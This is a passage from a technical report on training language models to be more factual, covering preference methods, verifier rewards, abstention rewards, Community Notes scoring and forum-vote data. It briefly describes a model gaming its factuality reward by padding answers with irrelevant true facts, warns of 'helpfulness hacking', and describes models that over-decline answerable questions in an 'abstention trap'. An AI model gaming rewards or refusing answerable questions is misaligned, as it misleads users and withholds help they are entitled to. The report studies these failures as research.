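*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model to prefer more accurate responses can make it less truthful if those responses were written with the help of retrieved documents. When Llama-2-7B wrote biographies from memory, 39.1% of its claims were true, and access to documents raised this to 55.4%. The researchers then used DPO to train the model to prefer the document-backed biographies to its own, after which only 23.5% of its claims were true when it wrote without documents. When the model instead wrote both responses in each pair from memory and the researchers used FActScore to choose between them, the share rose slightly from the original 39.1% to 41.6%.

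Their full method, also called FLAME, therefore relies on what the model can already say. A model first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. A request for a brief history of coffee does, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. For factual prompts, the model learns to imitate answers sampled from its own earlier version instead of answers written by people. The DPO stage then uses pairs that rank responses by how well they follow instructions. For factual prompts only, it adds pairs that rank responses by the share of their claims that retrieved documents support.

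Lin and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-70B. With standard training, DPO made the model better at following instructions but raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0, largely because its answers became longer. FLAME produced 28.5 false claims and more true ones, so 47.9% of its claims were true, compared with 42.3% for standard training. It also won 51.2% of comparisons with the standard model on AlpacaEval. When the researchers used only the factual pairs after the standard imitation stage, 47.1% of claims were true, but the win rate fell to 40.8%.

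FLAME's gain on biographies came from the imitation stage. Its DPO stage lowered the share of true claims there from 49.5% to 47.9%, but raised it by about five and seven percentage points on the two other sets of factual questions.

### Mask-DPO

FactTune and FLAME give each response a single score, so DPO raises the probability of everything in the chosen response, including its errors, and lowers that of everything in the rejected one, including its true statements. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, avoid this by labeling each sentence. The log-ratio that DPO calculates for a response is a sum over its sentences, which makes it easy to leave some out:

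score of chosen response = sum of log[π(s) / π₀(s)] over its true sentences

score of rejected response = sum of log[π(s) / π₀(s)] over its false sentences

Here π(s) and π₀(s) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give sentence s after the prompt and the preceding sentences. Suppose the chosen response reads, "Yo-Yo Ma is a cellist. He was born in Paris in 1953." Mask-DPO rewards the first sentence and ignores the second, which gives the wrong year. Because it labels whole sentences, it also ignores the true claim that he was born in Paris. An ignored sentence still remains in the context when the model is trained on later sentences.

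Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own answers to about 8,000 questions, after a checking model, ANAH-v2, had labeled the sentences. On test questions about other topics, the share of true sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs reached 68.4%, so the masks account for about a third of the gain. ANAH-v2 also graded this test. On FActScore, which wasn't used to label the training data, the score rose much less, from 19.4% to 25.6%, and ordinary DPO reached 23.4%.

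On biographies, which the model hadn't trained on, the share of true claims rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. False claims per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, but true claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model became more accurate partly by saying less. That tradeoff may be good for medical advice, but the percentage alone doesn't show it.

### Why true but unfamiliar facts may teach a model to invent

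Lin and colleagues think their document-backed biographies did harm because the biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned. Suppose a training text correctly gives an obscure composer's birth year as 1847, which the model hasn't learned. Training can make "1847" more probable by storing this one fact, or by strengthening a general tendency to give a precise year even when the model hasn't learned it. That tendency affects the model's answers about every obscure person, and most of the years it produces will be wrong.

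The best support comes from experiments in which models learned by imitation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes evidence that training on facts a model probably already gets right improves test accuracy and reduces overfitting.

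*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews two findings that suggest how this happens. After learning new facts, models became more likely to produce the names in the training answers, even in unrelated contexts. When asked unfamiliar questions, they imitated the training answers to other unfamiliar questions. If so, training a model on answers that admit ignorance should teach it to do the same when a question is unfamiliar.

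Most of this research used short questions answered without documents, and the imitation experiments don't show that preference pairs have the same effect. Gu and colleagues did repeat the main finding with pairs. When the model wrote the chosen responses with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, training on the pairs lowered its share of true sentences from 49.2% to 39.4%. But they suspect this happened for a different reason. Because the two responses came from different prompts, a model can learn to imitate the style of an answer written with a document at hand. After training, theirs wrote more than twice as many sentences, and most were false. Lin and colleagues' model also went from 36 to 48 claims per biography after training on document-backed text.

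Another test by Gu and colleagues is evidence against the strongest form of the explanation. They trained the Llama model on pairs written entirely by a different model, InternLM2-7B, which had presumably learned some facts that Llama hadn't. The share of true sentences still rose, to 59.4%, though far less than with Llama's own responses. The two models have probably learned many of the same facts, so this isn't a clean test either. A better one would keep the prompts, length and style the same and vary only whether the model had already learned the facts. For now, there is good reason to avoid pairing document-backed chosen responses with unaided rejected ones, but it's less certain that unfamiliar facts cause the damage.

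### F-DPO: one truth label per response

FactTune, FLAME and Mask-DPO create new pairs from the model's own answers. F-DPO, introduced earlier, repairs pairs that already exist. Chaduvula and colleagues give each response a label h, which is 0 if the response is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For a pair with chosen response W and rejected response L, they calculate:

Δh = h(L) − h(W)

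This difference is 1 if only the chosen response is factual, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 if the labels match. The method has four steps.

1. **Label.** GPT-4o-mini labels the responses in Skywork's preference dataset, which has about 80,000 pairs.
2. **Add errors.** A language model rewrites correct answers to include two or three plausible mistakes. The researchers use these rewrites to balance the mixture of pairs.
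3. **Flip.** If Δh is −1, the two responses swap places along with their labels, so Δh becomes 1.
4. **Train.** The model trains with a modified DPO loss that demands a larger margin when Δh is 1.

The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 only the chosen response is factual, in 15,000 both are, and in 10,000 neither is.

The new loss starts from the log-ratio margin in ordinary DPO:

m = log[π(W | x) / π(L | x)] − log[π₀(W | x) / π₀(L | x)]

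This margin measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the chosen response. F-DPO subtracts a penalty λ from it when only the chosen response is factual:

loss = −log sigmoid( β · (m − λ · Δh) )

When the labels match, the penalty disappears and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

To see what the penalty does, look at the weight that scales each pair's push on the model:

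weight = sigmoid( −β · (m − λ · Δh) )

Ordinary DPO gives a pair less weight as the model learns it. With β = 0.1 and m = 40, the weight is sigmoid(−4), or 0.018, so the pair has almost no further effect. Setting λ = 100 raises the weight to sigmoid(6), or 0.998. The table shows how the weight changes during training for a pair in which only the chosen response is factual.

| Margin m | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO, λ = 20 | F-DPO, λ = 100 |
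|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.99995 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 | 0.500 |

With λ = 100, these pairs keep nearly their full weight in training long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it. The weight can't rise above 1, which may be why Chaduvula and colleagues saw diminishing returns from penalties above 100. A pair with a wrong truth label also keeps nearly all its weight, so label errors can do more damage than in ordinary DPO.

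The exact numbers depend on β, which Chaduvula and colleagues don't state. The value 0.1 is the default in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the training library they used. If β were 0.01, the same penalty would only raise the weight at m = 40 from 0.40 to 0.65.

### Results and ablations

Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with λ = 100. The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini counted as hallucinations.

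| Model | Before training | After DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than DPO in all seven, but it left Gemma-2-2B worse than before any preference training. The improvement in Gemma-2-9B, from 7.2% to 6.8%, is too small to mean much. All the rates are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 test prompts, so that improvement would be two answers. Other differences are much larger than chance would explain. Over three repeated runs with Llama-3.2-1B, the average rate was 41.3% for DPO and 29.2% for F-DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point.

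These results also suggest that responses containing unfamiliar facts don't necessarily teach a model to make things up, at least when truth labels determine which response is preferred. All seven models trained on the same fixed set of responses, which can't have come mainly from each model's own memory, yet six of them hallucinated less after F-DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the flipping rule and the penalty separately on five models, and trained F-DPO without the pairs in which both responses were false. The table again shows hallucination rates.

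| Model | DPO | Flipping only | Penalty only | Full F-DPO | F-DPO without both-false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% | 6.2% |

The penalty helped more than flipping in four of the five models. The formula suggests why the penalty works even without flipping. If only the rejected response is true, Δh is −1, so the formula adds 100 to the margin and the pair's weight falls to almost zero. The penalty alone thus nearly removes the most harmful pairs, and flipping restores them with the true response preferred. With the penalty only, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B have identical results in all three reported measures, which may be a copying error.

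In a test of dataset size, Qwen2.5-14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% when trained on a quarter of the pairs and 1.2% when trained on either half or all of them. The main experiment, which also used all the pairs, gave 0.8%, so differences of about 0.4 percentage points probably aren't meaningful.

### Tests outside the training data

TruthfulQA gives the most independent evidence because its multiple-choice scores don't depend on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Chaduvula and colleagues report it only for Qwen2.5-14B, their best model. On questions with one correct option, its accuracy was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. On a version with several true options, the score rose from 35.7% to 53.1%. However, the model's written answers moved slightly further from the reference answers, which Chaduvula and colleagues attribute to shorter, more cautious wording. Training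 the model to imitate factual answers had the opposite effect, so each kind of training scored well on only one of the test's two parts.

F-DPO helped less on AlpacaEval, because its prompts are ordinary requests on which most of the models already had low hallucination rates. It lowered the rate in four of the seven models and raised it slightly in the other three. Qwen3-8B, which improved the most in the main experiment, did worst here. Its hallucination rate rose from 1.7% before training to 3.0%. Its helpfulness score was 8.00 out of 10, compared with 8.21 after ordinary DPO, and the share of inadequate answers rose from 3% to 6%.

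On AlpacaEval this model became less helpful and less factual, but it improved on both measures on Chaduvula and colleagues' own test set. Overfitting to the kind of prompts in its F-DPO training data may explain this better than the local trade-off between helpfulness and factuality that Chaduvula and colleagues describe.

### How far to trust the truth labels

GPT-4o-mini supplied both the truth labels and the main scores, but it followed different instructions for each task, which reduces the overlap between them. For scoring, it was told to give credit for correct answers and not be a harsh critic. For labeling, it was told to be extremely strict and mark a response as a hallucination if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify. Under the labeling rules, the one-word answer "Canberra" might fail for leaving something out. The label therefore measures a mixture of truth, precision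 and completeness.

The labels also depend on what GPT-4o-mini learned in training. FActScore compares claims with an article, but F-DPO's labeler is given only the question and the answer. If the model learned a myth as fact, it will mark the correction as false, and the flipping rule can reverse a correct preference. The penalty then gives the reversed pair nearly full weight.

A single yes-or-no label also penalizes long answers, because one wrong detail makes the whole response count as false. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has about a 45% chance. Flipping preference pairs based on this label will tend to favor short answers even when the long ones are just as accurate per claim. Scores that count claims avoid this bias, though they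 treat a wrong birth year and a wrong drug dose as equally serious.

F-DPO does not change the 22% of its pairs where both answers are false. Chaduvula and colleagues argue for keeping these pairs, mainly because Qwen2.5-14B's hallucination rate tripled without them. But removing them lowered the hallucination rate in two of the five models and raised the average factuality score in four, including Qwen2.5-14B. Counting the false claims in each answer would at least make some of these pairs useful, by showing which answer has fewer.

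## Checking claims against evidence during rating and training

GPT-4o-mini generated F-DPO's truth labels without consulting any sources. Developers can instead provide evidence when someone judges an answer or a program rewards it.

### Help for the judge

In 2021, OpenAI introduced WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and attached quotations to its answers. Raters could then compare a claim with a quoted passage instead of researching it themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite, from 2022, also quoted its sources, but DeepMind warned that a claim can have a supporting source and still be false. For instance, a forum post about cooking steak can support the false claim that searing seals in the juices.

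LLM judges can also do the searching. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues built a judge that first decides whether to fact-check a response, run code or check arithmetic. The fact-checker splits the response into claims and searches the web for each one. The judge then reads the results and picks the better response. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary judge decides. The table shows how often judges picked the correct response.

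| Test | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5, short prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On factual answers, a better prompt helped GPT-4o almost as much as web search did, and adding search to that prompt gained only two more points. Running code made a much larger difference. Without it, the judges did worse than chance, probably because GPT-4 had written all the incorrect programs and the judges favored its style.

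The tools also caused some errors. On simple programming tasks, accuracy fell by up to nine points. On hard arithmetic problems, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools outperformed every judge with tools, although the tools helped on another mathematics test. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 mistakes on subjects the tools were not designed for. In nine, the judge chose the wrong tool, for example by checking facts when the better response was a refusal on safety grounds. They do not report a price per judgment, but the tool steps used most of the computing in their experiments.

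A critic model points out possible errors for a person to judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", mostly in tasks that didn't involve code. But it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a rater to mark a correct answer as wrong. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

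### One training step with a factuality reward

Checking can also replace the preference label altogether, with a verifier scoring each answer while the model trains. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, did this at Meta with the following reward:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that web search results support. B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Answers in the wrong format get a score of −1.

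Suppose someone asks a model, "Who is Leon Wildes?" and it writes four answers. A second model lists the claims in each answer, searches for evidence and marks which claims the evidence supports. The counts in the table are invented, but the weights, λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, are from Meta's main experiment.

| Answer | Supported claims | Share supported | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
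| Full biography, preferred by the judge | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.77 | +0.02 |
| "He is an immigration attorney." | 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Two careful sentences | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| One sentence about him, then facts about immigration law | 24 of 25 | 96% | 0.92 | +0.18 |

The training algorithm, a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then makes answers with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable. Here it most strongly reinforces the answer that hardly discusses Wildes. Meta's researchers saw this happen in an early experiment, when the model wrote that it knew little about Wildes and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

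If the reward were the share of supported claims, the one-sentence answer would tie for first. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces this advantage and gives an answer with no claims a reward of zero. But it also favors longer answers over shorter ones with the same accuracy, including those padded with irrelevant facts. In this example, the biography beats the padded answer only if μ is above about 0.26.

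In Meta's experiments, a weight of 0.1 was enough to help. Training Llama-3.1-8B for supported claims alone raised the share of its claims that were supported from 45.0% to 69.7%, but an outside judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. With the relevance term, the share was 68.1%, and GPT-4o preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. The number of supported claims per answer also rose, from 23.5 to 29.0. No people checked these results.

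Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time needed to check each answer from two minutes to under five seconds, but this took 32 high-end graphics processors, as many as they used for training.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise, so an answer that makes no claims gets 1.

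The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the damage, because the model would decline mostly on questions it is unlikely to get right. Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 65% of the time, and says "I don't know" 5% of the time. Even if training removed every wrong answer, correct answers would still outnumber "I don't know" by six to one. On a harder question, where the model starts out correct 2% of the time and says "I don't know" 5% of the time, the same training would lead it to say "I don't know" 71% of the time.

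Long answers are harder to protect. As with F-DPO's labels, one wrong detail makes the whole answer fail, which favors short answers.

In their tests on Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims barely changed. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% when the reward counted supported claims. However, they stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general test, which probably helped keep the side effects small.

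Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, found larger side effects with a similar but stricter reward, which gave zero to any answer with an unsupported sentence, even if nothing contradicted it. They then added a checklist. For each question, two language models listed the points a good answer should cover, and a third merged the lists. Their combined reward was:

reward = 0.5 · (no unsupported sentence) + 0.4 · (checklist score) + 0.1 · (preferred to the original model's answer)

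An unsupported sentence now costs half the reward instead of all of it. The table compares this reward with its main parts.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B: fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer | DeepSeek 8B: fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
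| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 14.9% | 0.528 | 34.5 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 |

Both models gave less information when trained with the support-only reward, and gave more but got more of it wrong when trained with the checklist alone. The combined reward improved support and coverage in both models, though Qwen gained only six points in fully supported answers. The support-only reward also cut Qwen's win rate in creative writing from 20.8% to 10.8%, while the combined reward raised it to 29.2%. These results call for some caution because one model helped both to build the checklists and to grade the answers.

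In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods, including FLAME and Meta's reward, and ran the same tests on all five. No method produced a substantial gain over the original model. With Meta's reward, the share of supported claims in biographies went from 35.1% to 34.2%, and accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% to 23.1%, partly because the model declined more questions. This run used only a tenth of the published training, so it doesn't show that the full method fails.

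FAITH, a method designed around short answers, had the highest share of supported claims in biographies, at 37.4%, but its answers averaged 0.6 claims each. On other factual requests, it usually made no checkable claim. It scored 10.1% when those answers counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded. As with Mask-DPO, the percentage means little without the number of claims.

Amatya and colleagues also argue that Meta's reward encourages padding, since 36% of the resulting biographies contained true but irrelevant claims. The reward does rise with the number of such claims, but the resulting model padded its biographies no more often than the other methods that wrote long answers. Across these methods, including Meta's, 36% to 46% of biographies contained such claims.

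### Making "I don't know" better than a wrong answer

For short questions with known answers, the reward can treat declining to answer as a separate outcome. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2019. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it to current language models in *TruthRL*, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

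If the model has a probability p of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. A model that is right 70% of the time would average 0.4 and should answer, while one that is right 30% of the time would average −0.4 and should decline. If "I don't know" scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, answering would score higher on average than declining whenever p was above zero, so the model would learn to guess.

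Training doesn't require the value of p, because GRPO compares the model's answers with one another. The table shows each answer's reward minus its group's average, for three groups of four answers. GRPO then divides these differences by the spread of rewards in the group, which doesn't change their signs.

| Four answers to one question | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one "I don't know", one wrong | +0.75 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
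| One correct, one "I don't know", two wrong | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| One "I don't know", three wrong | none | +0.75 | −0.25 |

Training encourages the model to decline when wrong answers outnumber correct ones in the group, and discourages declining when correct answers are in the majority.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions and tested it on four, with retrieved documents to consult. On average, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, and correct answers rose from 37.7% to 44.4%. When the reward treated "I don't know" as an error, the model answered more questions correctly (52.2%) but got nearly all the rest wrong.

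Developers can change how cautious the model is by changing the reward for declining. With a reward of a, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being correct is above (1 + a) / 2, so the threshold is 25% at a = −0.5 and 75% at a = 0.5. On one test, the model declined 15.4% of questions with a = −0.5, 24.0% with a = 0 and 33.7% with a = 0.5. Wei and colleagues recommend zero because it gave the best score for correct minus wrong answers, but that score gives no credit for declining. If each "I don't know" counted as half a point, a = 0.5 would score slightly higher than a = 0, 51.6 to 49.2. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

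The checker matters just as much. When a simple rule-based program replaced the LLM that graded answers, the model declined to answer about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. The program may have rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference, which would teach the model that answering is never rewarded.

Even with a good checker, models can become too cautious. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain only wrong answers and "I don't know", so the model learns to decline before it learns to answer better. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with TruthRL's reward, it declined 83.0% of questions and answered only 11.9% correctly.

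Their remedy, KARL, rewards "I don't know" only when none of the model's sampled answers is correct. If at least one is correct, it penalizes declining as much as a wrong answer. An earlier stage of training applies a plain right-or-wrong reward to part of the data, which encourages the model to attempt an answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, when the model has no documents to consult.

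| Training | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

With KARL, the rate of correct answers was 7.8 points higher than with TruthRL's reward, and the rate of wrong answers was 5.2 points higher. This is among the best results of 2026 for short questions, but whether it is an improvement depends on the use. For questions about drug doses, TruthRL's more cautious model might be preferable.

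KARL's rule can also reward lucky guesses. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, 57% of groups of eight answers will contain at least one correct answer, and in those groups the reward discourages the model from admitting that it doesn't know. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, instead lowers the reward for declining gradually as the model's estimated ability on the question rises, with a correction when the model declines too often overall.

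### Agreement between people who usually disagree

All these rewards need a document or a known answer. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, relies on a crowd instead. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't publish a note just because most raters like it. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that predicts each rating:

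predicted rating = m + a + h + v · w

Here m is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and a is the extra generosity of this rater. The rater's viewpoint is v and the note's is w, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint is h. The system fits these numbers to past ratings and shows a note if h is at least 0.40.

Suppose m is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are −1 or +1. Ninety raters at −1 rate a note 1, and ten at +1 rate it 0. The average rating is 0.9, but the formula fits these ratings exactly with w = −0.5 and h = 0.1, so the note stays hidden. If each group's ratings had averaged 0.9, w would be 0 and h would be 0.5, high enough for the note to be shown.

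The real system also pulls h towards zero so that notes need more evidence. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the effect is like starting every note with about nine neutral ratings. The second note would then need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), including Community Notes staff, propose training language models on this signal. A reward model would predict how different kinds of rater would judge a note, estimate h from those predictions and use it as the reward. The team calls this reinforcement learning from community feedback, but didn't train a model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) did train a model, using a method of the same name, but its feedback came from scientific citations.

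A narrower use of the signal already exists. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes an AI note writer with a small network, trained on past posts, that predicts which posts are likely to earn a published note. The writer uses these predictions to choose which posts to write about, but they don't show whether a draft is true.

Agreement across viewpoints filters out claims that only one side believes, but not mistakes that both sides share. The myth about searing steak isn't political, so a note that repeated it could get a high score. A true note that one side rejects would stay hidden. Li, De and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but are wrong. They suggest having AI systems debate a note's merits in front of the raters, who would still decide.

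Direct evidence on accuracy is limited but encouraging. For a 2024 article in the medical journal JAMA, researchers checked a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged nearly all of them accurate. That subject has unusually many official and scientific sources, and the people who wrote the notes were not trained to maximize a score. The result may therefore not carry over to other subjects or to models trained on the ratings.

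Hidden notes are also poor examples of false claims, because many may be hidden only for having too few ratings. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that most notes never appear publicly and that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Raters can tag a note as containing incorrect information, and those tags would be closer to a truth label than the overall score.

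### When evidence is missing, divided or borrowed

Rewards that count supported claims treat a true claim as an error if nobody has written it down, as FActScore does. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of the verifier's decisions. Where the two agreed, 97% of the claims it had accepted were supported, but so were about a third of those it had rejected. When they used the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of web search, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. A reward that penalizes only contradictions instead lets through an invented detail about an obscure person if no document mentions it. Topics and languages without volunteers get no Community Notes, according to a 2025 study of the program across languages.

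Conflicting sources are another difficulty. Chen, Asai and colleagues compare each answer with eight passages, and an answer can lose its whole reward because of a single contradiction. If each passage independently had a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting a true answer, the answer would fail 34% of the time. With a reward that counts claims, the answer loses credit only for the disputed claim, but a language model still has to choose which source to rely on.

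Web search can also return the kind of user-generated content that the verifier is supposed to check. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected their documents by searching the web with a reference answer, apparently one an OpenAI chatbot had given a user. If that answer repeated a myth, the search would tend to find pages repeating it. According to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), crowdsourced fact-checking also tends to rely on existing work, in this case by professional fact-checkers, so it may become less accurate if platforms stop paying for that work.

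No document can settle a question of value. A verifier can check the statistics in an argument about abortion but not whether its conclusion is right, and rewarding supported claims may favor whichever side cites more figures. Agreement across viewpoints is more useful for these questions because it can identify wording that both sides accept as fair. But X's formula places everyone on a single line of disagreement. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds a second line to test whether one is enough. If one isn't enough, a note that appeals to both political camps could still be one-sided on an issue that divides people along other lines, such as religion.

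## More data or better data

A large set of unreliable labels can be as useful as a small set of reliable ones, provided the errors are random. A short calculation gives the required size.

### What random errors cost

Suppose careful raters slightly prefer one answer, which gets a share of 1/2 + d of their votes. If chance flips a share e of the labels, the lead d shrinks to (1 − 2e)d, as shown earlier. With n labels on a nearly tied pair, the measured share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). To be reasonably sure which answer is ahead, the lead should be at least two standard errors:

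(1 − 2e) · d ≥ 1/√n, so n ≥ 1 / [(1 − 2e)² · d²]

Each label is therefore worth only (1 − 2e)² of a clean one. A pair with a lead of five percentage points takes 400 clean labels to settle, about 1,100 labels if 20% are flipped, and 10,000 if 40% are. Noise increases the number of labels needed proportionally more for lopsided pairs, but a handful is still enough to settle those.

The factor (1 − 2e)² also appears in Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for robust training. A guarantee in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) implies the same factor, apart from a logarithm. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds a similar squared factor for inattention. If a rater judges carefully half the time and clicks at random the other half, they get a quarter of near-ties wrong by chance, so four of their labels are worth one careful label.

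The lead is squared too, so halving it quadruples the number of labels needed. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) adds that the choice of pairs matters, because comparisons are more informative when they link many different answers.

Training tolerates a lot of random noise in the labels. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated raters chose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from what a noiseless rater would have picked. The results followed the same scaling pattern as with clean labels, though slightly less closely.

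Systematic bias, unlike random error, doesn't average out with more labels. If a shared liking for confident wording reduces the true answer's lead by b, that lead becomes (1 − 2e)d − b. In the example with a five-point lead and 20% random flips, any bias above three points puts the false answer ahead.

### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest test of cheap labels gave better results than this might suggest. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), working for the Chinese company Alibaba, collected replies from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora. They subtracted each reply's downvotes from its upvotes and counted the asker's acceptance as one more upvote. For each question, they sampled two replies with different totals and marked the higher-scoring one as chosen. They describe no correction for posting time like the one in SHP, and nobody checked whether the replies were true.

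They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model, on 800,000 pairs from each forum. The table shows how often the resulting reward models picked the right answer on four kinds of test, where guessing would usually be right about 50% of the time. RM-Bench includes pairs in which one answer is correct and the other contains a planted error.

| Source of pairs | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Questions with known answers | Chatbot Arena votes |
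|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 84.4% | 72.5% | 62.1% | 62.8% |
| Stack Exchange's mathematics site only | 83.3% | 75.0% | 62.0% | 62.9% |
| Reddit | 77.0% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Quora | 69.0% | 60.9% | 57.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of forum changed the RewardBench score by 15 points, even with the same number of pairs. The researchers therefore used only Stack Exchange for the main experiment. They gathered about 15 million pairs, nearly all the site could supply, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, showing each model every pair once.

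The effect of more data depended on the test. On three tests with planted flaws, such as factual errors or well-written answers that miss the point, the loss fell steadily for all three models as the data grew. On six tests of knowledge, mathematics, code and following instructions, the smallest model didn't improve at all. The mid-sized one improved a little on two but got worse on some of the hardest, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the largest improved on all six. On three tests of subjective preference, including Arena votes, more data didn't help any of the models.

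### Why unchecked votes can teach a model to spot errors

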